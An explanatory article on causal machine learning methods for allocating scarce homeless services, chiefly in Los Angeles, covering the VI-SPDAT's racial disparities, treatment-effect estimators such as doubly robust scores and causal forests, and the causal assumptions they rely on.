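# Causal machine learning for allocating scarce social services, and the gains in equity claimed for it

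## What problem are these methods meant to solve?

Causal machine learning for allocating scarce social services is a family of statistical methods for deciding who should get a place in a programme when there are too few places. Analysts use an agency's past records to estimate how much difference each programme would make to each applicant. They then search for the assignment of places that would produce the most good outcomes, sometimes with a rule about how different groups must fare. Researchers have applied the approach to refugee placement and job programmes, but the largest body of evidence concerns homeless services in the United States, much of it from Los Angeles.

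Los Angeles County has far more homeless people than permanent housing units, though published figures differ. Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025), in *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, put the county's homeless population in January 2024 at 75,312 and its permanent housing at 22,266 units, most of them already occupied. Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, give a similar number of people but around 28,600 units. Both papers mistakenly describe all 75,000 people as unsheltered, meaning that they sleep outdoors, in tents or in vehicles, when the total includes people in shelters. According to the State of California's *Los Angeles County* accountability page, 49,509 of the 71,201 homeless people in the planning area that covers most of the county were unsheltered in 2024.

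The disagreement about units may be due to differing definitions. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), the joint city and county agency that runs the count, includes short-term rent subsidies as well as long-term supportive housing in its "permanent housing" category (*LA CoC Shelter Count & Housing Inventory Count*), so a total for that category will exceed one that leaves out the subsidies. A firmer official figure for supportive housing alone covers only the City of Los Angeles. Szabo (2025), in *Interim Housing Beds and Permanent Supportive Housing Units Open Within the City*, reported 22,648 open units in February 2025, up from 17,202 at the end of 2023.

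The 2026 count put Los Angeles County's homeless population at 73,040. LAist's *After 2 years of declines…* (2026) reports that this is 1.2% more than a year earlier, a change within the margin of error. About 49,000 of them live on the streets, according to Crosstown's *Four charts on the Los Angeles homelessness crisis* (2026). The system housed 23,532 people in 2025, down from about 28,600 in 2024. LA County Homeless Services & Housing's *A Statement on the 2026 Homeless Count* (2026) attributes the drop to state funding cuts that led to a pause in new rent subsidies. LAist reports that for every person housed over the past year, about 2.3 newly homeless people sought help.

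Even these figures overstate the supply open to new applicants, because they include occupied units. The Homeless Strategy Committee's *City Performance Measures* (2026) covers supportive housing that the City of Los Angeles helps to fund. In the established buildings, 99% of available units had either a tenant or a match in progress. Among households that had spent more than 90 days in city-funded interim housing and qualified for a supportive home, one in six had a match. In practice, allocation therefore means deciding who gets each of the few units that become vacant or newly open.

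### Housing programmes, coordinated entry and the records

The programmes differ widely in cost and intensity. Permanent supportive housing, the most intensive and scarcest type, combines a long-term subsidised home with support services. Rapid rehousing is a short-term rent subsidy with less support. In Los Angeles, the Time Limited Subsidies programme pays towards the rent of a private apartment for up to two years. People who get neither supportive housing nor a rent subsidy may still receive services such as a day shelter or childcare. Homes of the same type can also differ in who is eligible. Johnston and colleagues note that the funding behind some supportive units restricts them to veterans or to people with an HIV/AIDS diagnosis.

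Federal law shaped how people reach these programmes. *Recordkeeping, logistics, and translation*, a study of homeless services as infrastructure, traces the national system to a 1987 act that brought together existing charities, hospitals and local governments. The HEARTH Act of 2009 integrated them further and led to a single set of data requirements. Providers in an area now pool their funding and planning through a Continuum of Care. Within it they run *coordinated entry*, a shared system that assesses people and refers them to housing, instead of each provider keeping its own queue. Someone might enter through an access centre, a street outreach worker or an emergency shelter. A worker assesses them, and staff later match them to a vacancy they qualify for. In Los Angeles, a few matchers in each of eight regions used to do this by hand, considering both the assessment score and what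 the caseworker knew. LAHSA took over the matching for supportive housing in July 2024.

The Homeless Management Information System is a database that records people's assessment answers, demographic details and contacts with outreach, shelter and housing. Tang and colleagues used these histories to define an outcome, whether a person returned to homelessness, which they could then link to the person's characteristics and the programme they received. The methods need such records to learn from, but the records may miss a return to homelessness if the person doesn't contact services afterwards.

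### The VI-SPDAT

To receive federal money, a local system must use an assessment tool that puts the most vulnerable people first. The most common choice has been the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), which combines earlier instruments from two organisations, OrgCode and Community Solutions. People answer questions about their housing history, risks, daily functioning and wellness, and their answers are scored from 0 to 17. Many communities followed OrgCode's recommended cut-offs: permanent supportive housing for scores of 8 to 17, rapid rehousing for 4 to 7, and services only for scores below 4, though case managers made the final decision.

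The bands are simple to explain, which is a merit in a public system. But Tang and colleagues object that neither the cut-offs nor the points for each answer rest on data about what the programmes achieve. The cut-off of 8 for supportive housing, for example, was not based on evidence that people who score above it do better there than with a rent subsidy. The cut-off also ignores supply. If 1,000 people in a region score 8 or more and 100 supportive homes come free, all 1,000 are still directed to supportive housing. LAHSA lowered the eligibility threshold on a newer assessment in April 2026. This did not in itself add any homes, but the Homeless Strategy Committee records that the pool of adults who qualified for supportive housing grew significantly.

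The creators of the VI-SPDAT have said repeatedly that they did not intend it to match people to housing. It has also done poorly at identifying who is at risk. A 2018 analysis by Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that the scores did not significantly predict whether people would return to homeless services. OrgCode called for alternatives in 2020. Los Angeles came to use the score to determine eligibility rather than priority, and has since moved to a revised questionnaire.

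The complaint most relevant to equity is that White clients score higher on the VI-SPDAT. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies by Cronley and by Petry and colleagues that found racial bias in the tool, and adds data from Allegheny County. The data cover 6,542 assessments of single adults, about two thirds of them from before the county dropped the VI-SPDAT in 2020. In that earlier period, White clients averaged 8.4 and Black clients 7.5, and 17.6% of the assessments of White clients led to enrolment with a housing provider, compared with 14.5% for Black clients. The racial difference in enrolment disappeared among people with the same score, which suggests that the disparity came largely from the scores rather than from staff treating equally scored people differently.

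Part of the gap in average scores could reflect real differences in need, because White clients in the sample were somewhat more likely to be chronically homeless and to have a disability. To check, Cheng and colleagues rescored everyone with the county's replacement tool, which uses administrative records to predict jail stays, psychiatric hospital stays and frequent emergency-room visits. The two groups averaged almost the same on its ten-point scale, 6.5 for Black clients and 6.3 for White clients. Among people with the highest predicted risk, providers had been enrolling White clients more often. This is decent evidence that the VI-SPDAT understated Black clients' risk, but it is not conclusive, because jail and hospital records also reflect policing and access to care.

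LAHSA found the same tilt towards White clients in Los Angeles. *AI-Augmented Prevention Science Needs Community-Engaged Prevention Science* (Rice and Young, 2025) describes a three-year investigation there that linked 71,747 assessments to health, justice and death records. Community advisers to the investigation, many of whom had been homeless, suggested that Black clients, among others, distrusted the interview and under-reported drug use, incarceration and victimisation. This would lower their scores, because the questionnaire awards points for such experiences. The advisers were drawing on experience, and the paper gives no measurement of the under-reporting.

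Los Angeles officials were most troubled by a different inequality, in how people fared after they were housed. A LAHSA committee reported in 2018 that Black people made up 9% of the county's population and 40% of its homeless population. They received supportive housing at rates equal to or higher than those of other groups, but returned to homelessness more often afterwards. Citing the same report, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, put the overall rate of return among Black people at almost twice the White rate. In Allegheny County, the visible gap was in who got a place, and a remedy for one gap may not reduce the other.

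### Predicting risk and estimating an effect

Replacing the VI-SPDAT with a more accurate predictor would leave a deeper difficulty in place. Take a woman who applies for housing. She would fare one way in supportive housing, perhaps another way with a rent subsidy, and perhaps a third way with services only. Statisticians call these her *potential outcomes*: what would happen to her under each programme, whether or not she receives it. Write Y(supportive) for her outcome in supportive housing and Y(services) for her outcome with services only, and let each equal 1 if she stays housed and 0 if she does not. The effect of supportive housing on her, compared with services only, is then

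Y(supportive) − Y(services).

Nobody can observe this difference. If she moves into supportive housing, the records will eventually show the first term, but the second will remain hypothetical. Analysts can at best estimate the average difference among people whose recorded characteristics match hers. This is the *individual effect estimate*, which the technical literature calls the conditional average treatment effect. The word "individual" is slightly misleading, since two people with identical records may respond quite differently.

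A *risk score* predicts how badly someone will fare, but not how much a programme would change that. Suppose two people want the one free place in a housing programme. Ruth has a 20% chance of stable housing without help and a 25% chance with it. Martin has a 50% chance without help and an 80% chance with it. An agency that ranks by risk gives the place to Ruth, because her chance of a bad outcome without help is 80% and Martin's is 50%. If the agency ranks by estimated effect instead, Martin gets the place, because the programme adds 30 percentage points to his chances and only 5 to hers.

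The difference adds up over many cases. Among 100 people like Ruth and 100 like Martin, 70 would end up stably housed with no programme. If the programme had 100 places, giving them all to people like Ruth would raise that number to 75, while giving them all to people like Martin would raise it to 100.

Vulnerable people can still be good candidates. If the programme had raised Ruth's chance to 70%, she would have been chosen under either ranking. The people at highest risk may gain most, least or about the same, which is an empirical question whose answer may differ between supportive housing and a rent subsidy. The moral question also remains open, since some people would house Ruth first because she is worse off, regardless of the totals.

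### The equity claim

The main argument for allocating by estimated effect is that it is more efficient, housing more people with the same number of units. Proponents also claim that it improves equity, and this claim takes two forms that need different evidence.

One form of the equity claim is that better matching would itself help disadvantaged groups, with no fairness rule. This is plausible. If the VI-SPDAT gives Black clients scores that are too low, an allocation that no longer depends on the score could remove that disadvantage. If Black clients return to homelessness more often because they have been getting programmes that suit them badly, better matching could help there too. But the result depends on who gains most from the programmes. If places go to those people, a disadvantaged group whose members mostly resemble Martin will do well, and one whose members mostly resemble Ruth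 will lose places. Even if the score is dropped, any under-reporting in the VI-SPDAT interviews could carry over into the new estimates, because Tang and colleagues take their applicants' characteristics from those assessments.

The other form of the claim is that an agency can deliberately impose fairness with little loss in overall outcomes. Tang and colleagues estimate that their policy without fairness constraints would have raised the rate of exit from homelessness in Los Angeles by 5.16%. They add that policies that are fair by race, in either allocation or outcomes, come at a "very low price of fairness", meaning that adding the fairness constraint worsens overall outcomes only slightly. However, Cheng and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kube, Das and Fowler in which fairness constraints could increase the rate at which people re-entered homelessness.

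Both findings can be right, because how much an equity rule reduces the number of people housed depends on how the gains are spread across groups. Suppose the Ruths all belong to one racial group and the Martins to another, and a rule requires the 100 places to be split equally between the groups. The expected number of people housed then falls from 100 to 87.5. If each group contains the same mix of Ruths and Martins, the expected number stays at 100, because the best 100 candidates already divide evenly between the groups.

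## How does machine learning estimate what a programme would do for one person?

The example of Ruth and Martin gave each person's chances with and without the programme, but an agency records only how people fared with what they received. The methods in common use all estimate the missing outcomes from those of people with similar characteristics who received something else, but they differ in how they do this.

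Let x stand for a person's recorded characteristics. Let T equal 1 if the person received the programme and 0 if not, and let Y equal 1 if the person stayed housed and 0 if not. Let m1(x) be the average outcome among people with characteristics x who received the programme, and m0(x) the average among those who did not. If the records contain everything that influenced both who got the programme and whether they stayed housed, then m1(x) − m0(x) is the programme's average effect for people with those characteristics. This is a strong assumption, and none of the methods removes the need for it.

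### Predicting the outcome under each programme

The simplest approach is to fit one model that predicts the outcome from a person's characteristics and the programme they receive. To estimate an effect, the analyst predicts the same person's outcome twice, changing only the programme, and subtracts one prediction from the other. Statisticians call this an S-learner, for "single".

*Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes* (Kube, Das and Fowler, 2023) does this for 13,940 households that used homeless services in one American metropolitan area between 2007 and 2012. It uses Bayesian additive regression trees (BART). A regression tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether their monthly income exceeds some amount, and predicts the same value for everyone with the same answers. BART adds together the predictions of many small trees,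 and gives a range of plausible predictions as well as a single best one.

The inputs were the service each household received and 35 features, including age, income, disability and calls to a homelessness hotline. The four services were emergency shelter, transitional housing, rapid rehousing, and prevention, which is short-term help for households about to lose their homes. The outcome was whether a household asked for help again within two years. Kube and colleagues left out permanent supportive housing because few households received it as their first service.

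The fitted model predicted each household's chance of return under each service open to it. For 1,561 households that were ineligible for prevention, the model ranked transitional housing first, rapid rehousing second and shelter third, with predicted chances of return averaging 39%, 43% and 46% respectively. The choice of service therefore changed the average prediction by at most seven percentage points, while predictions varied far more from household to household.

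Fitting a single model to all the records at once keeps its estimates stable, but the programme is then only one input among dozens. To limit overfitting, which means treating chance variation in the data as a real pattern, flexible models usually reduce the influence of inputs that improve the predictions only slightly. If the programme has a modest effect, the model therefore tends to pull its estimate of that effect towards zero and make the effect look the same for everyone.

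Fitting a separate model for each programme prevents this. One model is trained on people who received the programme and another on people who did not, and the difference between their predictions is the estimated effect. This method is called a T-learner, where the T stands for "two". But each model is trained on only part of the data. In the records that Kube and colleagues used, 6,216 households received prevention and only 844 received rapid rehousing, so the model for rapid rehousing would have to estimate the role of 35 features from 844 households. The errors of the two models can also add up. If one prediction is 3 points too high and the other is 3 points too low, the estimated effect is wrong by 6 points, which is twice the average gap between shelter and rapid rehousing in the example above.

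A refinement, the X-learner, uses each group's model to fill in the other group's missing outcomes, then models the resulting differences directly (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2025, *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*). This makes better use of the larger group's records, but any error in the filled-in outcomes carries over into the estimated effects.

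### Weighting by the chance of getting the programme

Inverse propensity weighting doesn't predict outcomes at all. The analyst estimates the *propensity score*, e(x), which is the probability that a person with characteristics x received the programme in the past. Suppose that people with a certain set of characteristics received it a quarter of the time. Each recipient then stands in for four people, and each non-recipient for one and a third. Every record gets the value

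T × Y / e(x) − (1 − T) × Y / (1 − e(x)),

and the average of these values estimates the effect. The method needs a correct propensity score and nothing else.

These values vary widely in practice. With a propensity score of 0.25, a recipient who stays housed counts as 4, a non-recipient who stays housed counts as −1.33, and anyone who does not stay housed counts as 0. With a propensity score of 0.01, a single recipient who stays housed counts as 100 and can dominate the average for a whole group. Small propensity scores are likely in homeless services, because rules such as the VI-SPDAT cut-offs steered most people with low VI-SPDAT scores away from supportive housing.

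### The doubly robust score

The doubly robust score starts from the outcome models and uses weighting to correct them. For each person it is

m1(x) − m0(x) + T(Y − m1(x))/e(x) − (1 − T)(Y − m0(x))/(1 − e(x)).

m1(x) and m0(x) are now the models' predictions of the outcome with and without the programme, e(x) is the estimated propensity score, T is whether the person received the programme, and Y is their actual outcome. The first two terms give the effect according to the outcome models. The third term, which applies only to people who received the programme, is the difference between their actual and predicted outcomes, scaled up using the propensity score. The last term is the equivalent for people who went without.

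Take people for whom m1 is 0.7, m0 is 0.5 and e is 0.25, and assume that all three numbers are correct. The programme raises their chance of staying housed by 0.2. A recipient who stays housed has a score of 0.2 + (1 − 0.7)/0.25, or 1.4. Four scores are possible:

| Received the programme | Stayed housed | Share of these people | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 17.5% | 1.4 |
| Yes | No | 7.5% | −2.6 |
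| No | Yes | 37.5% | −0.47 |
| No | No | 37.5% | 0.87 |

The scores average 0.2, the true effect, when weighted by how often they occur. No single score is close to 0.2, and two of them could not be effects, because a programme cannot change anyone's chance by more than 1. A score of −2.6 means that a recipient did worse than predicted and that recipients with these characteristics are rare enough to carry a large weight, not that the programme harmed the person.

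The scores have a standard deviation of about 1.1. Over 100 such people, their average estimates the effect with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.21, which is too wide to distinguish an effect of 0.2 from zero. Over 10,000 people, the margin shrinks to about ±0.02. Weighting alone would also average 0.2 in this example, but its scores vary more, so it would need nearly three times as many records for the same precision.

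A second advantage, which gives the "doubly robust" method its name, is that the average is correct if either the outcome models or the propensity score is right. Suppose the model had put m1 at 0.6 when the truth was 0.7. The first two terms would then give an effect of 0.1 instead of 0.2, but recipients would do better than predicted by 0.1 on average, and the correction would add that 0.1 back. If the outcome models were right and the propensity score wrong, people would do as predicted on average, so the correction would average zero. The protection fails when both are wrong. With m1 at 0.6 and the propensity score mistakenly at 0.5, the average would be 0.15 instead of 0.2.

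To estimate individual effects from the noisy scores, analysts fit one more model that predicts the score from people's characteristics, a method called the DR-learner. They can also average the scores within a group, or over the people a proposed allocation policy would select. With several programmes, they calculate a prediction and its correction for each programme, then compare any two programmes.

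The corrections work only if each person's outcome was not used to fit the models whose predictions it corrects. A very flexible model can fit its data so closely that its prediction for each person nearly equals that person's actual outcome. Y − m1(x) would then be close to zero, and the correction would nearly vanish even if the model predicted badly for everybody else. *Cross-fitting* prevents this. The analyst divides the records into, say, five parts, fits the outcome and propensity models on four of them, and calculates scores for the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives everyone a score from models fitted without their record. Sharma and Wilder (2024) calculated their scores this way in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*.

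### Causal forests

A causal forest averages many causal trees, each grown on a random sample of the records. A causal tree splits people into groups whose estimated effects differ as much as possible, rather than their outcomes as in an ordinary regression tree. It then compares recipients with non-recipients inside each final group. *Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026) lists a default of 2,000 trees in its software settings.

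When assignment was not random, the forest also needs the two estimates used in the doubly robust score. *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?* (Yu and Sun, 2024) treats causal forests as an extension of an older regression technique. The analyst subtracts from each person's outcome the average for people with the same characteristics, and subtracts the propensity score from T. The first difference measures how much better or worse the person did than expected, and the second measures how far T was from their predicted chance of getting the programme. If the two differences rise and fall together within a group, the programme appears to work for that group.

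When a tree searches thousands of possible splits for large differences in effect, some splits will by luck put several successful recipients on one side. If the same records are used both to find the split and to measure the effect, that luck will be mistaken for a benefit. The standard remedy, "honest" estimation, uses one part of the data to choose the splits and another to measure the effects, which leaves fewer records for each task. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) finds that honesty works reasonably well when effects differ little or the differences are hard to detect. When effects differ more strongly, an honest forest can need up to 27% more data to be as accurate as one built without honesty.

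Honesty in this sense does not correct for missing information. *United in Currency, Divided in Growth* (2026) points out that causal forests still assume that the recorded characteristics account for who received which treatment.

### Accurate predictions and accurate effects

Kube and colleagues chose BART partly because it predicted well. Its AUC was 0.75, meaning that in a random pair of households, one that returned and one that did not, the model gives the higher risk to the one that returned about 75% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5. Its calibration was 0.9999, meaning that the predicted number of returns almost exactly matched the actual number.

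Both figures are weaker evidence than they look. Plain logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.74 and a calibration of 0.9996. This calibration measure compares only totals, so a model that gave every household the same 28.6% risk, the overall rate of return, would score a perfect 1. The totals also matched when Kube and colleagues checked each service separately. But all these checks compare what happened to a household with the prediction for the service it actually received. The allocation they then built depends on predictions for the services a household did not receive, and the records contain no outcomes to check those against.

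A model can predict outcomes well and still be wrong about a programme's effects, because getting the effects right improves predictions very little. A programme might go to half of all applicants and raise their chance of a good outcome from 47.5% to 52.5%, a worthwhile gain for an agency with thousands of applicants. Yet a model that ignored the programme and predicted 50% for everyone would have a mean squared error only 0.25% higher than a model that got the effect exactly right. Choosing the model with the best predictions would therefore barely favour the one with the right effect.

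A further problem is *confounding*, the distortion that arises when something missing from the records influenced both who got a programme and how they fared. Suppose caseworkers tended to give rent subsidies to people with relatives nearby, and the database had no field for relatives. If 70% of subsidised people stayed housed and 50% of the others did, a model that predicted 70% and 50% would be perfectly calibrated in both groups. The estimated effect of the subsidy would be 20 percentage points, even if the relatives accounted for the whole difference. More records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the error.

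Randomised trials allow a better check, because chance decides who gets the treatment. Chen and colleagues applied 17 methods to two trials of aspirin for stroke, with about 40,000 patients in total. They fitted each method on some patients and tested it on the rest. In the fitting data, patients predicted to benefit did better on aspirin, and those predicted to be harmed did worse. Among the held-out patients, this pattern disappeared for all 17 methods, although the predictions of outcomes remained accurate. Stroke care is very different from housing, and aspirin may help most patients about equally. Still, the trials had no confounding and more patients than most homeless-services datasets have households, so poor records of who received what cannot explain the failure.

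### How precise are individual estimates in social data?

The effects of social programmes are hard to estimate because they tend to be small and people's outcomes vary for many other reasons. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a working assumption among researchers that effects in social domains "are often noisy zeroes". Liu and colleagues add that effects are much harder to estimate than the risk a person faces without help.

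In a recent trial, Rhode Island randomly selected some new claimants of unemployment benefit each week for compulsory meetings with a job coach. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum, 2026) estimates from data on 23,549 claimants that selection raised annual wages by $1,153 on average. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from $166 to $2,141, because wages varied so much between people (the standard deviation was around $36,000). For a subgroup a tenth of that size with the same average effect, the interval would be roughly −$2,000 to $4,300. An estimate for people who share an exact age, education and past wage uses even fewer cases, so it depends heavily on the model's assumptions about everybody else.

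Li and colleagues also ran causal forests, using six characteristics and fitting a separate forest to the few hundred claimants in each week. The estimated wage effects were positive for everyone in the study, and largest for older workers. But each estimate is an average, smoothed across all the weekly forests, and it can be positive even when some of the people it covers lost out. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that all participants benefited, though they describe this part of the work as exploratory.

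Comparisons across many datasets are also discouraging. Yu and Sun drew 43,200 samples from 12 randomised trials in which assignment was made non-random, as it is in ordinary records. They fitted 16 models to each sample and judged the results against held-out trial data. In 62% of cases, the individual estimates were less accurate than assuming that the programme had no effect on anyone. Where assuming the same effect for everyone was more accurate than assuming no effect, only 20% of the individual estimates were more accurate still. Yu and Sun think that tuning the models to each problem would help, so a careful team might do better.

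The more sophisticated methods did not perform best. Causal forests did worse than assuming no effect 76% of the time, doubly robust learners 59% to 71%, and separate models 64% to 77%. The range for single models was 6% to 52%, and a single model built from boosted trees did best overall. Its advantage may come less from finding differences in effects than from pulling its estimates towards zero, which helps when most effects are close to zero.

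*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tests that explanation with data from two trials, in Pennsylvania and Illinois, that offered jobseekers a bonus for finding work. Each method was used to estimate the effect of the offer on what people had earned before it, which is zero for everyone. When the methods used the same underlying prediction model, the single-model approach had the smallest error in both trials. In Pennsylvania, the doubly robust learner's squared error was about 16 times as large.

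The order reversed on data about a job-training programme. Jung and colleagues combined people's real characteristics with simulated earnings, so they knew the true effects, and used two comparison groups. The single model's squared error was nearly ten times the doubly robust learner's with one comparison group and about five times with the other. An agency working from its own records doesn't know which method would have the smaller error.

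The same tests covered causal foundation models, a new type of system that learns from many simulated datasets and then estimates effects in a new dataset without further training. No method was consistently best. One foundation model had the smallest error of any method in the Illinois test but was among the worst on job training, while another did best with one of the job-training comparison groups.

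Some researchers are designing estimators for small effects. *Denoised IPW-Lasso for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation in Randomized Experiments* (2025) describes one that removes some of the noise from the weighted outcomes before modelling them, and reports better accuracy in simulations than causal forests or the X- and DR-learners. The method relies on randomised data, which homeless services rarely have. Better records might improve estimates more than a better algorithm would. Sharma and Wilder examined five trials, including trials of job training, grants to poor families and smaller school classes. In most of them, the recorded characteristics were not enough to estimate individual effects accurately, even though assignment was random.

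The four scores show why averages over groups are a more realistic goal. *Evaluating Program Sequences with Double Machine Learning* (2025) averaged such scores over groups of unemployed people. One of the long programmes worked particularly well for people fluent in the local language and significantly less well than average for those with limited language skills.

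## What must be true for the estimates to be causal?

Averaging over a group reduces noise in an estimate but leaves any bias in place. Analysts can estimate a programme's effect from old records only if certain assumptions hold about how staff placed people, what those people received, and how their outcomes were recorded. They cannot confirm most of these assumptions from the records, so they have to argue for them from what they know about the agency.

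In the formulas below, X stands for a person's recorded characteristics, T for the programme they received, Y for their recorded outcome, and Y(t) for their potential outcome under programme t.

### Exchangeability

Exchangeability means that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the programme each person received had nothing to do with how they would have fared under it:

Y(t) ⊥ T | X, for every programme t.

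The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". The condition holds if the records contain every common cause of placement and outcome. An analyst can then use the outcomes of people who received only services to estimate how similar people in supportive housing would have fared with services alone.

Tang and colleagues call this assumption "likely reasonable" for Los Angeles, because case managers used the VI-SPDAT to set priorities and the questionnaire covers a wide range of vulnerabilities. Vayanos and colleagues make a similar case. They acknowledge that unrecorded information from case conferences, where matchers and caseworkers discuss individual clients, may have influenced some placements, but they think this was rare. They also say that it cannot be verified from the data.

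Some evidence suggests that records capture most of what caseworkers act on. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Discretionary Trees*, studied placements in St. Louis between 2007 and 2014, when the city had no formula and caseworkers relied more on their own judgement. A model using 34 recorded features still predicted very well who would go to an emergency shelter and who to transitional housing, with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.94.

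But high predictability does not establish exchangeability. An analyst estimates an effect by comparing people with similar records who received different services, and the records do not explain why their services differed. Pokharel and colleagues found that such decisions were far from random. When caseworkers gave transitional housing to households that simple rules would have sent to a shelter, those households had larger predicted gains than randomly chosen ones. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that caseworkers were using their knowledge and experience. If so, some of that knowledge is probably missing from the database.

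In Los Angeles, too, the assessment score did not fully determine who got which service. Vayanos and colleagues acknowledge that a case conference could decide that someone's score misrepresented their vulnerability, and that rapid rehousing was allocated by referral in a "more ad hoc" way. Blackwell and Gross (2026), in *Does Rapid Re-Housing Reduce Homelessness?*, studied 3,620 people who enrolled in rapid rehousing there in 2019. They report that some projects and caseworkers applied informal criteria, such as having a job or a rental unit ready to move into, and that staff assessed some people only after they had enrolled and others not at all. A person with a rental unit ready is likely to do better than someone without one, whatever their questionnaire score.

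Tang and colleagues' records run from 2015 to 2019, so this evidence applies to them directly. Later rules formally allowed discretion. Under the Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System's *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023), adults could qualify with a score of 8 or through case conferencing, and they usually needed identity documents before staff would match them. King County, Washington, also used case conferencing, and the federal housing department's *Qualitative Case Study of the Coordinated Entry for All System* records concerns about how it worked there.

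Overall, the defence of exchangeability is more convincing for supportive housing, where the score carried real weight, than for rapid rehousing.

### How hidden selection can favour one group

Suppose again that the database has no field for relatives, and that half of all applicants have a supportive relative. The programme raises the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.8 for people with such a relative, and from 0.3 to 0.4 for everyone else, so the true effect is 0.10 for everybody. Caseworkers place 80% of the people with a supportive relative in the programme, and 20% of the people without one.

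Among those placed, four in five have a relative, so their success rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. Among those not placed, one in five has a relative, so the rate is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38. The difference between the two rates gives an apparent effect of 0.34, more than three times the true effect of 0.1.

Suppose that caseworkers select in this way in only one ethnic group, A. In group B they place half of the applicants regardless of relatives, so 60% of those placed succeed, compared with 50% of the rest, and the estimated effect is the correct 0.10. An optimiser with 100 places and 100 applicants from each group would give every place to group A, although the true effect is the same in both groups. It would predict 34 extra successes, but the real number would be 10, as it would under any other division of the places.

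Simple checks would not reveal the problem. Caseworkers placed half of each group, and 55% of each group succeeded overall.

Hidden selection can also work against a group. Suppose caseworkers in group A had favoured people *without* a relative, placing 80% of them and 20% of the others. Success would have been 0.48 among those placed and 0.62 among the rest. The programme would then appear to harm group A, which would lose its places because its caseworkers had put the worst off first.

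This makes differences in estimated effects between groups hard to interpret. Blackwell and Gross estimate that securing a home with a rapid rehousing subsidy reduced later use of homeless services by 42% among White participants, 29% among Hispanic participants and 26% among Black participants. The subsidy may have worked better for White participants, but landlords, credit histories or caseworkers could also have made the selection stronger in one group than in another. The percentages alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

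### Positivity

Positivity requires that everyone had some chance of receiving each programme:

P(T = t | X = x) > 0, for every programme t and every set of characteristics x.

Liu and colleagues use a stricter version, which requires the chance to exceed a fixed minimum. This is more useful in practice because a one-in-a-million chance would leave almost nobody to learn from.

Eligibility rules break this assumption by design. Under the VI-SPDAT bands that Vayanos and colleagues describe for Los Angeles, people who scored 12 or more were meant to get supportive housing, those who scored 8 to 11 either supportive housing or rapid rehousing, and everyone else rapid rehousing. If staff had followed these rules strictly, no one with a score of 5 would have entered supportive housing. A fitted model would still produce an estimate for someone with that score, but it would be extrapolating from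 people with higher scores. The policy recommended for young people was similar, and *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data* (2022) describes it as an eligibility structure.

Kube and colleagues report that one such rule made about a quarter of their households ineligible for prevention, and they did not let the optimiser assign those households to it. The same St. Louis records have another gap. Prevention and rapid rehousing depended on federal stimulus money after the 2008 recession, so households that arrived before this funding began had no chance of receiving either.

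Positivity can also fail because places are scarce, even where no rule forbids a placement. In the Los Angeles data from 2015 to 2017, site-based supportive housing had places for only 4.6% of the people assessed. Many combinations of characteristics must have had few recipients or none. Tang and colleagues list positivity violations among the possible reasons their policy fell short of the best achievable result.

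Analysts can drop people whose estimated chance of receiving a programme was close to zero. This makes the remaining estimates more trustworthy, but analysts cannot use them to judge whether the cut-offs were sensible, because that depends on how low scorers would do in supportive housing.

Staff discretion helps with positivity, because exceptions to the rules produce the missing comparisons, but it tends to undermine exchangeability. If someone with a score of 5 got supportive housing, staff at a case conference probably knew something that the questionnaire didn't record. That person is then a poor stand-in for others who scored 5.

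### Consistency

Consistency requires that a person's recorded outcome be their potential outcome under the programme they received:

Y = Y(t) whenever T = t.

For the estimates to be causal, "rapid rehousing" must refer to one thing. If the programme has several versions, the outcome under rapid rehousing, Y(rapid rehousing), has no single value.

The help people received from rapid rehousing in Los Angeles varied a great deal. Rent support could usually last up to two years, but participants who secured a home received an average of seven months' rent. Families got about $2,420 a month and individuals $1,044. Some staff handed out lists of possible flats, while others went to viewings with their clients. In Blackwell and Gross's sample, only 63% of enrolled people secured a subsidised home within a year, and the rate ranged from 17% to 100% across providers. If a dataset counts everyone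 who enrolled as having received the programme, it groups people who had months of rent paid with people who had none.

An average over all these versions can still be useful if a new policy would deliver them in the same proportions to the same sorts of people. That is doubtful here, because caseworkers adjusted the length and size of the subsidy to each person's circumstances. A policy that sent different people to rapid rehousing would probably change the mix of subsidies they received.

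The comparison programme can be even less uniform. Tang and colleagues treat "services only" as no treatment, but the category includes street outreach, homelessness prevention, emergency shelter and childcare. In the data that Vayanos and colleagues used, it covers people who had left homelessness by moving in with family or finding their own housing, and the outcome is whether they still had a home a year later. People in the "services only" group therefore seem to have already found somewhere to live, so their outcomes are weak evidence about applicants who receive no housing and find none.

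### No interference

One person's outcome must not depend on which programmes other people receive. For n applicants,

Yᵢ(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = Yᵢ(tᵢ).

Scarcity makes it hard to believe that one person's subsidy has no effect on another person's outcome. Suppose 100 people are looking for a home and only 60 flats are vacant. Without subsidies, 60 people find one. An agency then subsidises 50 people, all of whom succeed, and the other 50 compete for the remaining 10 flats. The success rate is 100% with a subsidy and 20% without, an apparent effect of 80 percentage points. But the number of people housed is still 60, so the subsidies only changed who got a flat.

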